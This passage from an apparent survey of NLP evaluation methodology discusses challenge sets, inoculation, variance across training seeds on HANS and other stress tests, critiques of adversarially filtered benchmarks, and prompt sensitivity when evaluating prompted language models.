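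In Naik and colleagues' figures, the stacked BiLSTM improved by about 10 points on the phrase it was trained on but lost nearly 8 on ordinary items. They write, however, that it got worse on all the tests.

The 100-item recovery on the negation test shows that ESIM can label such items, but given this result, it may have learned only to ignore the added phrase. A researcher could check this by training the model on several phrases and testing it on unseen ones. Items in which negation affects the label would provide a further check, because a model that had learned to ignore every "not" would fail them.

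Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in reading comprehension. In Adversarial SQuAD, each passage ends with an extra, misleading sentence. After training on 400 examples, the BiDAF model closed more than 60 percent of the gap between its scores on the original and adversarial questions, but its score on the original questions fell by about 7 percent. The extra sentence always came last, so the model could improve by ignoring the end of the passage.

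### The same model trained a hundred times

Training involves chance, so part of a score on a challenge set may be luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, each time from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer, which picks the label, and in the order of the training examples.

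On MNLI's matched validation data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the items on average. On HANS, which tests whether models mistake shared words for entailment, the copies differed enormously on some kinds of non-entailed pair:

| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
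| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager …") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds | 5% | 28% | 55% |

One copy of BERT never correctly classified examples like "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", while another copy classified them correctly two times out of three. The copies' MNLI scores did not predict this difference.

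Most of the spread in scores on non-entailed pairs can't be explained by some copies simply answering "entailment" less often, because all the copies scored between 93 and 98 percent on entailed pairs with the same kind of word overlap. The best copy's informedness was therefore at least 55 + 93 − 100 = 48 points, and the worst copy's was at most 5 + 98 − 100 = 3 points.

The standard deviation for all five kinds together was 12 points. If a researcher trains one model with a new method and one without it, and the method does nothing, the two scores will typically differ by about

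12 × √2 ≈ 17 points

Ten runs of each method reduce this uncertainty to about 5 points. More test items would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the training. HANS has 5,000 non-entailed overlap pairs, so a confidence interval based on the number of items would be about 1 point either way for a score of 28 percent. That interval applies to one trained copy of BERT and does not account for variation between copies. In the experiment that introduced HANS, BERT scored 16 percent on these pairs, about one standard deviation below the mean of the hundred later runs.

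Training length also affects HANS scores. Min and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs, as earlier researchers had, but they note that training for more than ten epochs significantly improves its scores. A low score after three epochs therefore describes BERT trained with that recipe and doesn't show what BERT is able to learn from MNLI.

### Which challenge sets are unstable

Most challenge sets vary less than this. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each and tested them on a wide range of sets. To explain the differences, they split the variance of accuracy into two parts. If *Cᵢ* is 1 when a run gets item *i* right and 0 when it gets it wrong, then for *N* items

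Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) × Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) × Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*), with the second sum over all pairs *i* < *j*

The first part is the variance that would remain if each item changed between right and wrong independently of the others. The second part comes from items that change together. The table gives standard deviations for BERT, in percentage points.

| Evaluation set | Across ten runs | If items changed independently |
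|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Spelling test | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Length test | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Negation test | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Word-overlap test | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Numerical test | 3.76 | 0.33 |

On the numerical test, the best and worst runs were about 10 points apart. Answers changing independently of each other account for less than 1 percent of the variance on that test, compared with more than half on MNLI. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the items in sets made by rule, which are so similar that a small change in the model changes its answers to many of them at once. Accuracy on the hard part of SNLI, whose sentences were written by people, is nearly as stable as on ordinary validation data. The figure for HANS is much lower than 12 points because it covers the whole set, and McCoy and colleagues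 found that accuracy on most of the other parts varied little.

The number of runs needed to support a claim therefore depends on the challenge set and the size of the effect. The pretrained models lost 18 to 31 points on the word-overlap and negation tests, where runs differed by less than a point, so variation between runs can't explain the drops. But a 5-point improvement on the numerical test in a single run is very weak evidence of a real gain.

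Choosing the final model carefully does not solve the problem. Researchers usually save several versions during training and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues found that validation accuracy hardly tracks accuracy on the word-overlap and numerical tests. When they instead chose the version using 80 percent of each challenge set and tested it on the rest, BERT's mean score on the numerical test rose from 41.1 to 48.2 percent, but the standard deviation between runs on the word-overlap test also rose, from 0.88 to 2.70 points. They recommend reporting several runs with both parts of the variance, and building challenge sets with more varied sentences.

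Inoculation experiments need repeating for the same reason. Liu and colleagues' smaller training samples were subsets of their larger ones, so good results at different sizes could all reflect one lucky draw of items. Several independent draws of 100 items would show how much the result depends on which items are drawn.

### The objection to building tests from failures

A more basic objection is that a test designed to make models fail may show little about what they can do. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) raise this objection to adversarial filtering, which keeps the examples that some existing model gets wrong. They agree that ordinary benchmarks have become too easy and contain too many shortcuts, but argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

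One of their reasons is that such a set can reward models for being different instead of better. Suppose models A and B each label 90 percent of all items correctly, and a researcher keeps only the items that A gets wrong. A scores 0 on them. B scores 90 percent if its errors are unrelated to A's, and 50 percent if it shares half of A's errors. The set excludes the items that A gets right and B misses, so B appears far better than A even though they are equally accurate overall. Filtering also removes the items that the chosen model already handles well, so a later model could lose those skills without its score changing.

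*Dynabench* (2021) describes the kind of project they had in mind, a platform on which people try to write examples that fool current models. In partial reply, it notes that other people can check the examples that models get wrong, which guards against bad labels, and that each new round of collection starts from the latest models, so the set does not stay tied to one model's weaknesses. Contributors could also look for examples that a model is merely uncertain about. These measures do not ensure that the examples cover the whole task.

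Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two question-answering benchmarks. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the validation items that the classifiers usually got right. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

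Filtering with a stronger model generally left items that were harder for all the other models, so the difficulty was not peculiar to one model. Most models scored 80 to 90 percent on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. However, filtering made comparisons between models less reliable. The ranking changed with the model that did the filtering, and nearly every model fell several places on the set it had filtered. Some of these changes are probably noise, since models that all score between 35 and 45 percent can change places over a few items. Annotators also agreed less on the remaining items, so some may have doubtful labels.

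ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a particular model, shows a similar bias. After training on SNLI and MNLI, most of the 18 models scored about a third on its second and third rounds, which is no better than guessing. RoBERTa-large, the kind of model the annotators had tried to fool in those rounds, scored markedly lower. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model used to build it.

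The objection applies most directly to hard subsets that a model selects. It is weaker against an edit that a researcher chooses in advance and applies to every item, because no model decides which items stay. Bowman and Dahl call diagnostic sets such as Naik and colleagues' helpful for studying particular failures, but object to using them to measure overall progress. They also name contrast sets as a promising way to improve benchmarks.

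### Models that researchers prompt instead of training

Researchers now usually give a language model instructions instead of training it on the task. Companies keep the weights of many commercial models private, so outsiders cannot retrain them from a different random seed. Researchers can still vary the prompt's examples and wording, and the amount of reasoning the model does.

The closest equivalent of inoculation is to put a few edited items with their correct labels in the prompt, then retest the model on both the original and edited sets. The results so far are mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that five examples with their nouns deleted did not improve models' accuracy on such items. In Aarnes and Setty's tests, examples of altered claims raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on such claims but lowered it on unedited true ones, much like the training that lowered ESIM's score on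 MNLI. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that examples work better when the method also explores explanations for the answers. Its tests include HANS, Naik and colleagues' stress tests and ANLI.

If a model does not improve when given five examples in its prompt, that is weaker evidence that it cannot do the task than if it does not improve after further training, because the examples leave its weights unchanged. An improvement needs the same controls as before. The examples should cover all three labels, since the model may otherwise copy the most common one, and the test should include an edit that the examples do not show.

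Rewording the prompt can partly substitute for changing the random seed, since both change something that should not matter. Romanou and colleagues made small changes to multiple-choice questions and found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt disturbed the ranking most. In the worst case, this padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 21.6 points per benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. These were general benchmarks, not NLI tests, but the results give good reason to distrust a comparison that uses only one prompt.

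To separate the effect of an edit from that of the prompt, a researcher can run the original and edited items with several prompts and calculate the drop for each prompt. A drop of 9 to 11 points with each of five prompts would be convincing evidence that the edit lowered accuracy. Drops ranging from 0 to 20 points could also average 10, but the effect would then depend on the prompt's wording. This method measures the stability of a single trained model, so retraining is needed to show whether another model trained in the same way would behave similarly.

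If a model's accuracy drop disappears when it reasons before answering, the model could already handle the edit but did not use that ability when it answered at once. In Yuan and colleagues' version of the negation test, GPT-4's drop roughly halved when it had worked examples and reasoned step by step, but because both changed at once, it is unclear which helped. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, missing function words or extra spaces. Reasoning made its answers more accurate overall but reduced the average drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Another language model also graded the written reasoning as worse when the questions were edited.

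This comparison requires a model that can run both with and without reasoning. Grok 4.7 cannot, so its unusual results on text without nouns may be unrelated to its reasoning.
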